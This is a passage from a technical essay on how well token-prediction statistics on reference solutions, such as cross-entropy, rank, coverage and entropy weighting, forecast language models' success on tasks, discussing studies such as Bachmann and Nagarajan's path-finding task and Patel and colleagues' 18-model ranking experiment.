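This lower bound is only useful for short answers. With a cross-entropy of 0.05 nats per token, a model writes a 20-token reference 37% of the time, but a 2,000-token one only about 4 times in $10^{44}$. The bound depends on the total cross-entropy over the whole solution, so we can infer little about it from the per-token average unless we also know the length.

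Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, reproduces the reference only if every reference token has rank 1. In the decompilation experiments, the reference token had rank 1 at 84.5% of positions on average. If positions were independent, all 100 tokens of a short function would have rank 1 with probability $0.845^{100}$, or about 5 in 100 million. Yet Mächtle and colleagues found that a randomly chosen program from the models' own output passed its tests 47% to 69.5% of the time. These figures exclude inputs for which no program compiled.

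Part of the explanation is that token positions aren't independent. Mistakes cluster in the harder solutions, so some easy ones match completely. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) trained a model to recover small programs from the weights of transformers built to run them. Given the true preceding tokens, the model predicted at least 90% of the tokens correctly in about 85% of the test programs, and every token in just over 30%. When it had to write the programs itself, 26% matched exactly. A model that ranks every reference token first will write the reference under greedy decoding, so compounding mistakes can't explain the drop to 26%. The difference must come from how the study decoded or counted.

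The more important explanation is that most problems have many correct solutions. The chance of success is the sum over all of them:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} p(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a solution has ten places where any of five wordings would work equally well, and a model always solves the problem but picks among the wordings at random. There are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, equally good texts, so the model reproduces the reference solution exactly only about once in 9.8 million attempts, even though every attempt is correct.

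Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance*, tried to measure how often a token disagreement matters. At chosen points in the text of a 4-billion-parameter student model, they let the student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher each continue for 50 tokens, then measured how far apart the continuations were. Of the tokens where the models strongly disagreed, about 29% led to continuations no further apart than is typical where the models agreed. In one example, the student wrote "and" where the teacher preferred "then", and the reasoning went on almost unchanged. The Spearman correlation between a token's loss and the divergence between the continuations was only 0.143.

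They then trained the student with less weight on the seemingly harmless disagreements. Its average score on 90 contest problems changed from 47.8% to 48.2%, a difference of less than half a problem. Putting less weight on an equal number of disagreements followed by large divergence lowered the score to 42.1%. So some disagreements matter a great deal, but the size of the loss is a poor guide to which ones. The proportions could differ on reference solutions, since the student wrote the text used here.

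### Compounding errors

Under teacher forcing, a model never continues from its own mistakes, so the statistics don't measure whether it would correct a wrong step or build on it and reach a wrong answer.

Researchers first studied this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to drive or play a game by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound so that the loss grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in situations that the expert encounters. If each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1, the expected total costs satisfy

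$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square appears because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first mistake and more steps that can go wrong after it.

In the worst case, the loss does grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite a formula by Kääriäinen for one such case, which fits the task of reading a string of digits and reporting after each one whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Each answer builds on the previous one, so a mistake makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake cancels it. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% when the previous answer is correct. Over 100 steps, a learner that always receives the correct previous answer gets 0.1 answers wrong on average, while one that relies on its own answers gets 4.7 wrong, and the bound allows up to 10.

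If a worked solution passes or fails as a whole, it counts as at most one failure, however many steps it has, and the bound falls to $T\epsilon$. This limits the chance of departing from the expert at least once. The bound is still useless at the error rates in the decompilation experiments. With $\epsilon = 0.155$ and 100 tokens, it limits the extra probability of failure to 15.5, but a probability can never exceed 1.

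The ability to recover from a mistake makes a large difference. Ross and colleagues also consider a learner whose wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the length $T$ if $u$ stays small. But here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the learner's own actions lead to, which a reference solution doesn't contain.

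Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility Matters*, derive a bound for language models that also uses the model's own text. It limits the gap between a student's and a teacher's success rates by adding up a term for each token:

$$|J_{\text{teacher}} - J_{\text{student}}| \le \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}_t}$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_t$ measures how much the two next-token distributions differ at position $t$, and the average is over texts that the student writes. Computing the bound requires generating text and a teacher that supplies probabilities, so it loses the main advantages of using a reference solution. The bound is also very loose. A divergence of 0.0002 at each of 100 tokens makes it equal to 1, which rules nothing out.

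### When longer tasks do not need more demonstrations

Long answers can still succeed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed learners trained by minimizing cross-entropy on an expert's demonstrations. The table shows how their upper bounds on how far the learner's reward falls short of the expert's grow, given $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each and an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $C$ is the logarithm of the number of policies the learner can choose from, or of the number available at each step if each step has its own policy.

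| Rewards | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total at most $R$ | $RC/n$ | $HRC/n$ |
| Up to 1 at every step | $HC/n$ | $H^2C/n$ |

The length $H$ doesn't appear in the first entry. If the total reward is limited and the same parameters handle every step, a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a shorter one, as long as the set of policies is no larger. Both conditions seem reasonable because language models use the same parameters at every position and a solution graded as right or wrong has a total reward of at most 1.

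The result also assumes that the learner could represent the expert's behavior exactly. This is doubtful when a small model predicts the tokens of solutions by a mathematician or a much larger model. If the expert's choices are partly random, quadratic growth can return when every step earns a reward, though Foster and colleagues show that it can be avoided when mistakes are easy to recover from. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the learner worse relative to the expert. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

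The product formula gives some intuition for why cross-entropy helps. If the total loss over a solution is 0.1, the model writes the whole solution at least 90% of the time, whether it has ten tokens or ten thousand. But the guarantee concerns how well a model learns from demonstrations, and it doesn't convert a model's cross-entropy on a new solution into a success rate. The total loss is also rarely near 0.1 for long solutions.

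### A path-finding task with one real decision

Even a model that makes no careless mistakes can seem much more capable than it is when it predicts a reference solution, because the first part of the solution may reveal the rest. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows this with a simple task. A graph has a start node in the center and several separate arms leading from it. The model is given the start node, a goal node at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of all the connections, and has to write the path from start to goal.

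The model only has to choose at the first step, and choosing correctly requires looking ahead along the arms or working backward from the goal. After that, each node has only one outward connection, so the model can look up the previous node in the list and copy the node it leads to.

Suppose a graph has five arms and the path is ten tokens long after the start. A model that guesses the arm and copies the rest gets the first token right 20% of the time and the other nine always. Its top-1 accuracy is (0.2 + 9)/10, or 92%, and its top-5 accuracy is 100%, but it solves only 20% of the problems. A second model's top choice is right for 90% of tokens, with mistakes falling independently at all ten positions. Its top-1 accuracy is lower, but greedy decoding gives the whole path 35% of the time.

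Cross-entropy is more informative here. The guessing model has a loss of 1.61 on the first token and zero on the others, so it gives the reference solution a probability of $e^{-1.61} \approx 0.2$, which is also its success rate when it samples. The lower bound becomes an equality because each problem has only one correct answer.

Weighting tokens by entropy can also help. The guessing model's entropy is 1.61 at the first token and zero afterward, so its entropy-weighted top-1 accuracy is 20%, and HE-SNR would count only the first token. This works because the model is unsure when it chooses an arm. If it confidently chose one at random, these weightings could miss the problem. Weighting by rarity wouldn't help in either case, since the nodes are all about equally rare.

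Scoring only the end of a solution makes the problem worse, because the guessing model gets a perfect score on the last nine tokens. Patel and colleagues still got better results by scoring only the last 1,000 tokens, but this is riskier for problems that depend on one early idea.

#### What the trained models did

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path about as often as they would by picking an arm at random, which is about 20% of the time with five arms.

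To check how the models were working, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node. The models then almost always followed the arm from that node to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The exceptions were graphs with many arms, where training was difficult.

The task isn't inherently hard, since accuracy rose sharply when the models learned to write the path backward from the goal, which made every step a simple lookup. Hiding the earlier part of the answer during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit even the training data that way. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that teacher forcing can keep a model from learning to plan, because the model can predict most of the answer by copying and has too little left to learn from.

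They regard compounding errors as a separate and less fundamental problem. A model that predicts each step well could still succeed if a program checked its work and backtracked after mistakes, but such a program can't extract a plan that the model never learned.

The backward version suggests checking whether a reference solution shows how to find the answer. If the solution traces the path back from the goal before stating the answer, a model can match it only by doing the lookups that solve the problem. A solution that states only the final path leaves out the work behind the one hard step. Many published proofs are closer to this second kind, since they open with a clever construction and give no hint of how the author found it.

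### Coverage: probability where it is needed

Cross-entropy gives the exact success rate when there is one problem with one correct answer, but averaging it over many problems can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose each problem has one correct answer. Model E gives that answer a probability of 5% on every problem. Model F gives it a probability of essentially 1 on 80% of the problems and 2 in a billion on the rest.

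| Measure | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cross-entropy | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| pass@1 | 5% | 80% |
| pass@10 | 40% | 80% |
| pass@100 | 99% | 80% |

Model E has lower cross-entropy than Model F, but it solves far fewer problems on the first attempt. It overtakes Model F at 32 attempts, so no single average could rank the two models correctly for every number of attempts.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that does depend on the number of attempts. They consider best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a grader picks the best one. If the grader recognizes correct answers, this succeeds exactly when pass@N counts a success. Let $\pi$ be the source of good answers and $\hat\pi$ the model. The coverage profile is

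$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of the source's answers that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to write than the source, so lower is better. Model E is 20 times less likely than the source to write the source's answer on every problem, so its $\mathrm{Cov}_{10}$ is 100% and its $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is zero. For Model F, both are 20%. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to match the source, up to a constant factor in the number of samples.

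Dividing by the source's own probability also corrects for harmless variation in wording. In the example with 9.8 million equivalent texts, a source that picks its wording at random is as unlikely to write the reference as the model is. The ratio is therefore 1 and coverage is perfect, even though the product of the token probabilities is tiny.

Cross-entropy is related to coverage but weakly. The average of the logarithm of the ratio is the KL divergence, which equals the total cross-entropy minus a constant that is the same for every model. Chen and colleagues show that

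$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\ln(N/e)}$$

for $N \ge e$. With a KL divergence of 3, as for Model E, this guarantees coverage within 10% only after about 29 trillion samples. In fact, just over 20 are enough to bring Model E's coverage figure to zero. The bound is so loose because it has to allow for models like F, with a few catastrophic failures.

On a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence of the trained models grew in proportion to answer length, while coverage stayed about the same. During training, KL kept improving even when coverage got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small $N$, but coverage predicted it better for large $N$. These results come from one synthetic task, and the theory assumes that the model can represent the source exactly and that the source gives good answers reasonably often.

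An evaluator usually can't compute coverage because it requires the probability the source assigned to its own answer, which is unavailable when the source is a human author rather than a language model. Chen and colleagues suggest running a tournament between checkpoints instead. On their task, this picked checkpoints with better pass@N than choosing the lowest KL did. Counting the reference solutions whose total probability falls below a threshold would be easier, but without the source's probabilities, it would again penalize solutions that are long or could be worded in many ways.

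### Probability on wrong answers

Success can also depend on how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question with four answer choices, where the right answer has a probability of 0.4. If each wrong answer has 0.2, the model's top choice is right. If one wrong answer has 0.6, the model's top choice is wrong. Cross-entropy is 0.92 in both cases.

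One study of five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks measured how strongly each question's score correlated with the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the listed choices reduced that share to 40%, and converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

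These shifts in probability among the wrong answers don't cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect the score if both remain much less likely than the right one, but the model can get the question wrong if one of them becomes more likely than the right answer. The researchers found that when the right answer's probability was below 0.5, it was a poor predictor of whether the model would get the question right.

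This is a good reason to use rank and margin alongside cross-entropy, since both depend on the strongest competitor. How much that competitor matters depends on how the model produces its final answer. A single sampled answer is right 40% of the time in both versions of the example. Greedy decoding always succeeds in one version and always fails in the other, and majority voting does the same with enough samples. However, the models in the study answered by scoring four fixed options, and a model that reasons at length can be right or wrong in many more ways.

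### What happened in Go

Go allows an unusually clear comparison between matching expert moves and playing well, because programs can play each other and the results are unambiguous. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a neural network trained to predict the moves of strong human players. The network chose the human move in 57% of new positions, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. This is top-1 accuracy under teacher forcing, with a recorded game as the reference. DeepMind found that small improvements in this accuracy went with large improvements in playing strength.

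DeepMind then improved a copy of the network through self-play, and the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. But the original worked better in AlphaGo's search, which explores many continuations. DeepMind suggested this was because people's moves cover a range of promising options, while the improved network concentrated on a single best move. Having good moves among the candidates mattered more for the search than having the best first choice, much as coverage matters more than pass@1 when a model gets many attempts.

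AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, learned entirely from self-play. For comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

Prediction accuracy was a good guide to playing strength while the networks were learning to play like strong humans, but it ranked them wrongly once one had learned a better way to play. The same could happen with reference solutions. A model that has learned a shorter proof will give a low probability to the first step of a longer one, which will lower its score. Using solutions from several strong authors should reduce this problem, but can't remove it if the model being tested is better than all of them.

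### Tasks that favor these statistics

The statistics should work best on problems that leave little freedom in how to solve them. In a small repair to an existing program, for example, the surrounding code determines most of the names, and only a few changes are sensible. HE-SNR's results fit this: the statistics predicted success much better when computed on software agents' commands and edits than on their written thoughts. An essay or an open-ended design has so many good versions that a model's disagreement with one of them is only weak evidence that it would do the task badly.

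Token predictions also predict task success better when the difficulty is spread through the solution. In a long calculation with every intermediate result written out, a model has to do some of the work at each step, so a weakness will show up many times. If a puzzle's solution consists of one inspired choice and its consequences, only one token is informative, or none if the choice comes before the scored part.

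Success should be easier to forecast on tasks where the model can recover from mistakes. If a programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, occasional slips matter less and step-by-step skill matters more. But when one wrong command deletes the data, success depends on avoiding a rare error, which barely affects an average over thousands of tokens.

Finally, the candidate models should be weaker than whoever wrote the solutions and should approach problems in broadly similar ways. Both conditions often hold for checkpoints from one training run, and for small models scored on solutions written by much larger ones. They are least likely to hold for a new frontier model, whose best methods may not appear in any reference solution.

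## Ranking different models on tasks they were not tested on

Checkpoints from one training run share a tokenizer, an architecture and most of their training data, which makes their predictions easy to compare. Finished models from different developers may share none of these. Patel and colleagues tested whether token predictions on reference solutions can rank such models on benchmarks whose scores were not used to build the ranking method.

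### Eighteen models and six benchmarks

The 18 candidates are open-weight reasoning models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. The "B" in their names stands for billions of parameters.

| Base models | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B; Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking; Nemotron-Cascade 8B and 14B |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, 14B and 32B |
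| Llama 3 (Meta) | R1-Distill-Llama 8B and 70B |
| Ministral 3 (Mistral) | Ministral-3-Reasoning 3B and 8B |
| OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | OLMo-3-32B-Think |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | SmolLM3-3B |

The R1-Distill models learned to reason from solutions written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. Nvidia made Nemotron-Cascade by post-training Qwen3 models. The researchers left out a 14B Ministral model because its benchmark results were inconsistent and sometimes worse than those of the 3B version.

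The benchmarks are all hard. AIME 2025 (30 problems) and HMMT (93) are mathematics contests, GPQA (448) covers graduate-level science, and USACO (307) covers competitive programming. The researchers also took 1,379 computer science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro and 382 hard questions on other subjects from SuperGPQA. Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B, all open-weight models, wrote the reference solutions.

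Each test had four steps.

1. Set aside two of the six benchmarks. There are 15 ways to do this.
2. Pick 60% of the models at random, or about 11.
3. Use those models' scores on the other four benchmarks to choose a metric or fit a ranker.
4. Rank all 18 models on the two benchmarks set aside, and compare the result with their real scores.

Repeating this with 20 random samples of models gives 300 fits for each method.

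### How well each method ranked the models

The table gives the size of the Spearman correlation between forecasts and real scores. "Web text" is cross-entropy on 10 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The last four rows use metrics from the library of 80.

| Method | Mean | AIME | HMMT | GPQA | USACO | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
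| rBridge | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Best single metric | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Three metrics | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| RBF RankSVM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Linear RankSVM | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In a list of 18 models, a correlation of 0.81 means that the forecast rank typically differs from the true rank by about three places (root-mean-square). The typical difference is about six places for web text and seven for a random order.

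A forecast can have a high correlation and still make one large mistake. If it ranked the best of 18 models 14th and put the other 17 in the correct order, its correlation would be 0.81. Someone choosing a model mostly wants to know which one is best, and the paper doesn't report how often the model ranked first was actually the best.

Some of the remaining errors may come from noise in the benchmark scores. Five runs of AIME's 30 problems produce 150 graded answers, so random sampling can leave a standard error of up to four percentage points, enough to swap the order of two models of similar ability. AIME and HMMT, the two smallest benchmarks, also have the lowest correlations for the linear ranker.

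Koh and colleagues designed rBridge to forecast a large model's reasoning performance from a small model's losses. Here it was used to compare finished models with different post-training, so its weak result is little evidence of how well it works for its intended use.

### Which metrics did the work

When the search could use only one metric, it selected a form of top-1 accuracy, roughly the share of positions where the model's first guess matched the reference, in nearly half of the fits. It selected the version weighted toward rare tokens in 32% of fits and the nearly identical unweighted version in 16%. It selected rank weighted by disagreement in 12% and unweighted top-5 accuracy in 7%.

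With three metrics, the most common choices were entropy weighted by itself (16%) and top-5 accuracy weighted toward common tokens (14%). Most of the 80 metrics were never chosen.

Switching from web text to the best single metric raised the correlation by 0.18, and using three metrics instead of one raised it by another 0.24. Combining metrics probably helps because each metric also reflects something other than ability, such as a model's overall confidence or its familiarity with the writer's style, and one metric can be used to correct another.

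Patel and colleagues also chose metrics using every model's score on all six benchmarks, to estimate the most that better metric selection could achieve. The best single metric reached a mean of 0.62, ranging from 0.43 on HMMT to 0.81 on SuperGPQA. The best three combined reached a mean of 0.88, ranging from 0.78 on USACO to 0.97 on GPQA. These three were entropy where the model disagreed with the reference, margin where the model was confident, and top-5 accuracy on common tokens, which had a negative coefficient.

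The result doesn't establish their conclusion that three metrics contain nearly all the ranking information in the library. They picked the best of tens of thousands of combinations and evaluated it on the same scores, so part of the 0.88 is probably luck. They also give no comparable figure for combinations of more than three metrics. The held-out results are more reassuring, at only 0.08 and 0.10 below these upper bounds.

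The method also needs scores from several benchmarks. With three benchmarks set aside and half the models used for fitting, the linear ranker still reached a correlation of 0.74. When only one benchmark was available for fitting, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models had scores. The low end of that range is no better than a forecast based on web text. With scores from only one benchmark, we can't tell whether a metric works in general or just happens to suit that benchmark.

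### Why cross-entropy failed on the same solutions

Patel and colleagues also measured plain cross-entropy on the reference solutions. On MMLU-Pro, its correlation with the scores was 0.27, compared with 0.52 for web text. With 18 models, that difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that switching from web pages to the reference solutions was enough to make cross-entropy a good predictor. The linear ranker, which used the same solutions, averaged 0.88 on this benchmark.

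One problem is that cross-entropy depends on a model's overall confidence. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, measured this effect by changing the temperature of Qwen3 base models. A temperature of 0.7 makes a model more confident without changing the rank of any token. The table gives cross-entropy in bits per token on a mix of books, web pages, code and papers.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 |
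|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.24 | 3.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.03 | 3.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.87 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.75 | 3.04 |

If the 14B model alone had become more confident, it would look slightly worse than the 4B model, even though its top-1 accuracy would be unchanged.

Confidence also depends on who wrote the text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On their own writing, the RLHF models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On human-written text, they were slightly less confident than the base models. A candidate model's cross-entropy on a reference solution may therefore partly measure how closely the solution matches the model's own style.

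Differences in overall confidence between models don't affect rank-based measures, but differences in style still do. Li and colleagues also tested the models on a version of Shannon's guessing game, and the RLHF models were worse at ranking the likely continuations of ordinary text. This may help explain why the best single metric, usually a form of top-1 accuracy, reached only 0.54.

### Where cross-entropy ranks models well

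In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 models from many developers on 12 benchmarks and found that cross-entropy closely predicts benchmark scores. They measured cross-entropy in bits per character, the average number of bits a program would need to store each character of a text if it used the model's predictions to compress it. The Pearson correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was about −0.95 within each of three areas (knowledge, coding and mathematics) and −0.93 overall. The correlation is negative because better models need fewer bits.

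The total of 31 models covers all three areas. Nineteen were general-purpose models, and the other 12 were specialists tested only on coding or only on mathematics. The researchers left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics correlation because their training data probably included some of the test problems. All three scored better than their cross-entropy predicted.

The correlation depended heavily on whether the text matched the subject being tested. Huang and colleagues used recent web pages to predict knowledge scores, Python code from GitHub to predict coding scores and mathematics papers to predict mathematics scores. The correlation was much weaker when they used web pages to predict mathematics scores or code to predict knowledge scores. The amount of text mattered less. The correlation stopped improving at around 3 million characters, so the 10 million tokens of web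 text in the 18-model experiment were probably enough.

They tested only base models because fine-tuning teaches models to predict answers to requests rather than arbitrary text, so fine-tuned models "are no longer general-purpose compressors". All 18 candidates in the other experiment had been post-trained.

### Does post-training explain the difference?

Post-training changes cross-entropy enough to change a ranking. Yuan and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions using a score that relates cross-entropy to computing cost. For ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, the score fell from 0.176 to 0.160 after post-training. If nothing else in the formula changed, cross-entropy rose from 2.61 to about 3.20 bits per token. That 0.59-bit increase is larger than the 0.49-bit gap between the 14B and 1.7B Qwen3 base models.

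Post-training raises cross-entropy more in some models than in others, which can change their ranking. Yuan and colleagues found larger increases in recent models with elaborate reinforcement learning, such as Qwen3. This training is meant to improve reasoning, so the models that gained the most on hard benchmarks may also have had the largest increases in cross-entropy on web text. The 18 candidates went through six different post-training recipes, so their increases could differ considerably.

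Li and colleagues found that RLHF models predicted text worse than their base models across nine collections, including conversations with chat assistants, even after further training on each collection. The experiment used Llama 2 and OLMo models, so the size of the effect may differ for the newer reasoning models discussed here.

The relationship can also break without post-training. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer pretrained models and found no clear correlation. This was partly because many models answered in the wrong format, which made their benchmark scores unreliable. On one benchmark, StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers before a short round of training on the format and one afterward. After giving every model this training and testing more languages and tasks, the researchers found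 a Pearson correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. Taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the models, so whether the relationship is linear or logarithmic doesn't affect their ranking.

Formatting is a less likely explanation for the 18 candidates, since their developers had already trained them to answer questions. The subject of the text is a more likely one. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared methods of shrinking language models for use in finance. Perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the methods correctly for classification tasks but not for questions requiring calculation, where GPTQ did worse than AWQ despite having better perplexity. Differences in post-training can't easily explain that result, because the paper compared ways of shrinking a model.

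The two main studies differ in other ways too. Because models split text into tokens differently, Huang and colleagues divided cross-entropy by the number of characters. Patel and colleagues don't mention doing this. The benchmarks in the 18-model experiment are also much harder, and success on them depends more on long reasoning, which web text rarely contains.

Post-training is probably the most important cause, but neither study isolates it. A direct test would measure bits per character on mathematics and science text for the 18 candidates and for the base models behind them. If the base models' results predicted the candidates' scores well, post-training would be the main cause. Even then, a base model's cross-entropy would be of limited use for choosing among finished models, because it probably couldn't distinguish Qwen3-8B from Nemotron-Cascade-8B, which come from the same family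 of base models and are the same size.

The two results are compatible so far. Cross-entropy on text about the relevant subject predicts the average ability of base models well, but it is poor at predicting which post-trained model will do best on a hard reasoning benchmark.

### How precise is 0.81?

Eighteen models is a small sample. A standard approximation for the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.81 is

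$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.81) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{18-3}}\right)$$

which runs from about 0.55 to 0.93. Averaging over six benchmarks removes some noise, but the same models appear in all six. Many are also close relatives, so they provide less information than 18 independent models would. The paper reports 0.81 ± 0.04, but the 0.04 is the variation between random samples of the models used for fitting. It doesn't measure how much the result would change with 18 different models.

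The same approximation gives web text an interval from −0.13 to 0.71, which overlaps with the ranker's. But both methods ranked the same models, and the ranker did better on every benchmark, so the evidence that it beats cross-entropy for these models is stronger than the evidence for the exact value of 0.81.

### Models the ranker already knew

The final ranking covers all 18 models, including about 11 whose scores were used for fitting. Those scores came from other benchmarks, but a model that is good at one kind of reasoning is usually good at others. A ranker could learn to recognize the predictions of particular strong models and place those models near the top again.

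The linear ranker is flexible enough to memorize models, since it has 80 coefficients and 11 models on four benchmarks provide only 44 examples. The penalty on large coefficients reduces this risk but doesn't rule it out. The formula with three metrics has far fewer parameters and still reached 0.78, which suggests that memorization isn't the main reason for the success.

Eighteen models form 153 pairs. If the ranker was fitted on 11 of them, only 21 pairs consist of two models new to it. A correlation of 0.81 corresponds to ordering about 81% of pairs correctly if scores and forecasts follow bell curves. A ranker could reach that by ordering 85% of the other pairs correctly and only 56% of these 21, barely better than guessing. There is no evidence that this happened, but reporting the correlation for the new models alone would show whether it did.

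Some of the benchmarks set aside for testing were also similar to those used for fitting. AIME and HMMT are both mathematics contests, and only one of the 15 splits sets aside both. In the other splits that test one of them, the ranker was fitted to scores from the other. The results are therefore better evidence for forecasting a new mathematics contest than for forecasting a task unlike any of the fitting benchmarks. Patel and colleagues did not test long-context tasks, open-ended writing or work by agents.

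### Relatives among the writers

Alibaba developed both Qwen3-Next-80B, which wrote a third of the reference solutions, and the base models of 12 of the 18 candidates. Models trained on similar data may predict each other's text more easily, much as the RLHF models predicted their own text more easily. The R1-Distill models learned from another developer's model, so Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 may also be related to some candidates despite their different names.

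It isn't clear whether the Qwen-based candidates' familiarity with the text would raise or lower the correlation. It would raise it if those candidates are also the better reasoners, and lower it if they aren't. An increase for this reason wouldn't carry over to other models. The paper averages the metrics over the three writers, which reduces the effect of any one writer but also hides it.

Comparing the rankings from each writer's solutions would be an easy check. A stricter check would leave an entire model family out of the fitting. The random samples can't leave out Qwen, because only six candidates have other base models and every sample of 11 therefore includes at least five built on Qwen.

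### Baselines that are missing

Cross-entropy and rBridge were weak baselines here, and the experiment didn't include two simpler ones. The simplest is the number of parameters. The candidates range from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and six of them are Qwen3 models that differ mainly in size. Ranking the candidates by size might work reasonably well without any reference solutions. It would work less well across families, where an older large model can perform worse than a newer small one. Without the comparison, we can't say how much better the token statistics predict success than size alone.

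The other is the average score on the remaining benchmarks, which the method already uses for fitting. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) takes a related approach. It uses a model's release date or training compute to estimate its general capability, measured as a common factor in benchmark scores or as a rating from users' votes. It then uses that estimate to forecast performance on a particular benchmark.

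Patel and colleagues object that such methods need useful benchmark scores for a broad set of models. Their own rankers also need scores, but only during fitting. After that, the rankers can place a new model using its token predictions on the reference solutions, without any test results for it. This advantage matters less for a finished reasoning model than for an unfinished one, since a developer can run a finished model on an existing benchmark with automatic grading in a few hours.

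No one appears to have published a replication of the 18-model experiment since the paper came out in May 2026. A useful replication would add both of these baselines and test the rankers on model families not used in the fitting.

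## Choosing training data and forecasting unfinished training runs

Developers make some of their most expensive decisions before they have a finished model to test. They choose training data before a large run begins, and during the run they decide whether to continue. Patel and colleagues tested whether token statistics on reference solutions could help with both decisions.

### The DataDecide testbed

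Developers often choose training data by training a small model on each candidate corpus, then training the large model on the corpus that gives the best results. They can't tell whether a rejected corpus would have been better for the large model, because they never trained a large model on it. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on every candidate so that researchers could check such choices.

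The study trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Some of the corpora are well-known collections of web text, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Many others come in groups, each made from a single collection. For example, five are versions of Dolma 1.7, four of which have one kind of text removed, such as computer code or Reddit posts.

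The 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on OLMES determines the true order of the corpora. OLMES is a set of ten multiple-choice benchmarks that mostly test general knowledge, school science and common sense. The test compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, without having it write an answer, and counts a question as correct if the right option has the highest probability.

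### Decision accuracy and the cost of training

Magnusson and colleagues judge a method by its decision accuracy, the share of pairs of corpora it ranks in the same order as the large models do. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so a decision accuracy of 0.85 means the method ranks 255 pairs correctly. A random ranking gets about 0.5. If there are no ties, decision accuracy is $(1+\tau)/2$, where $\tau$ is the Kendall correlation, so 0.85 corresponds to $\tau = 0.70$.

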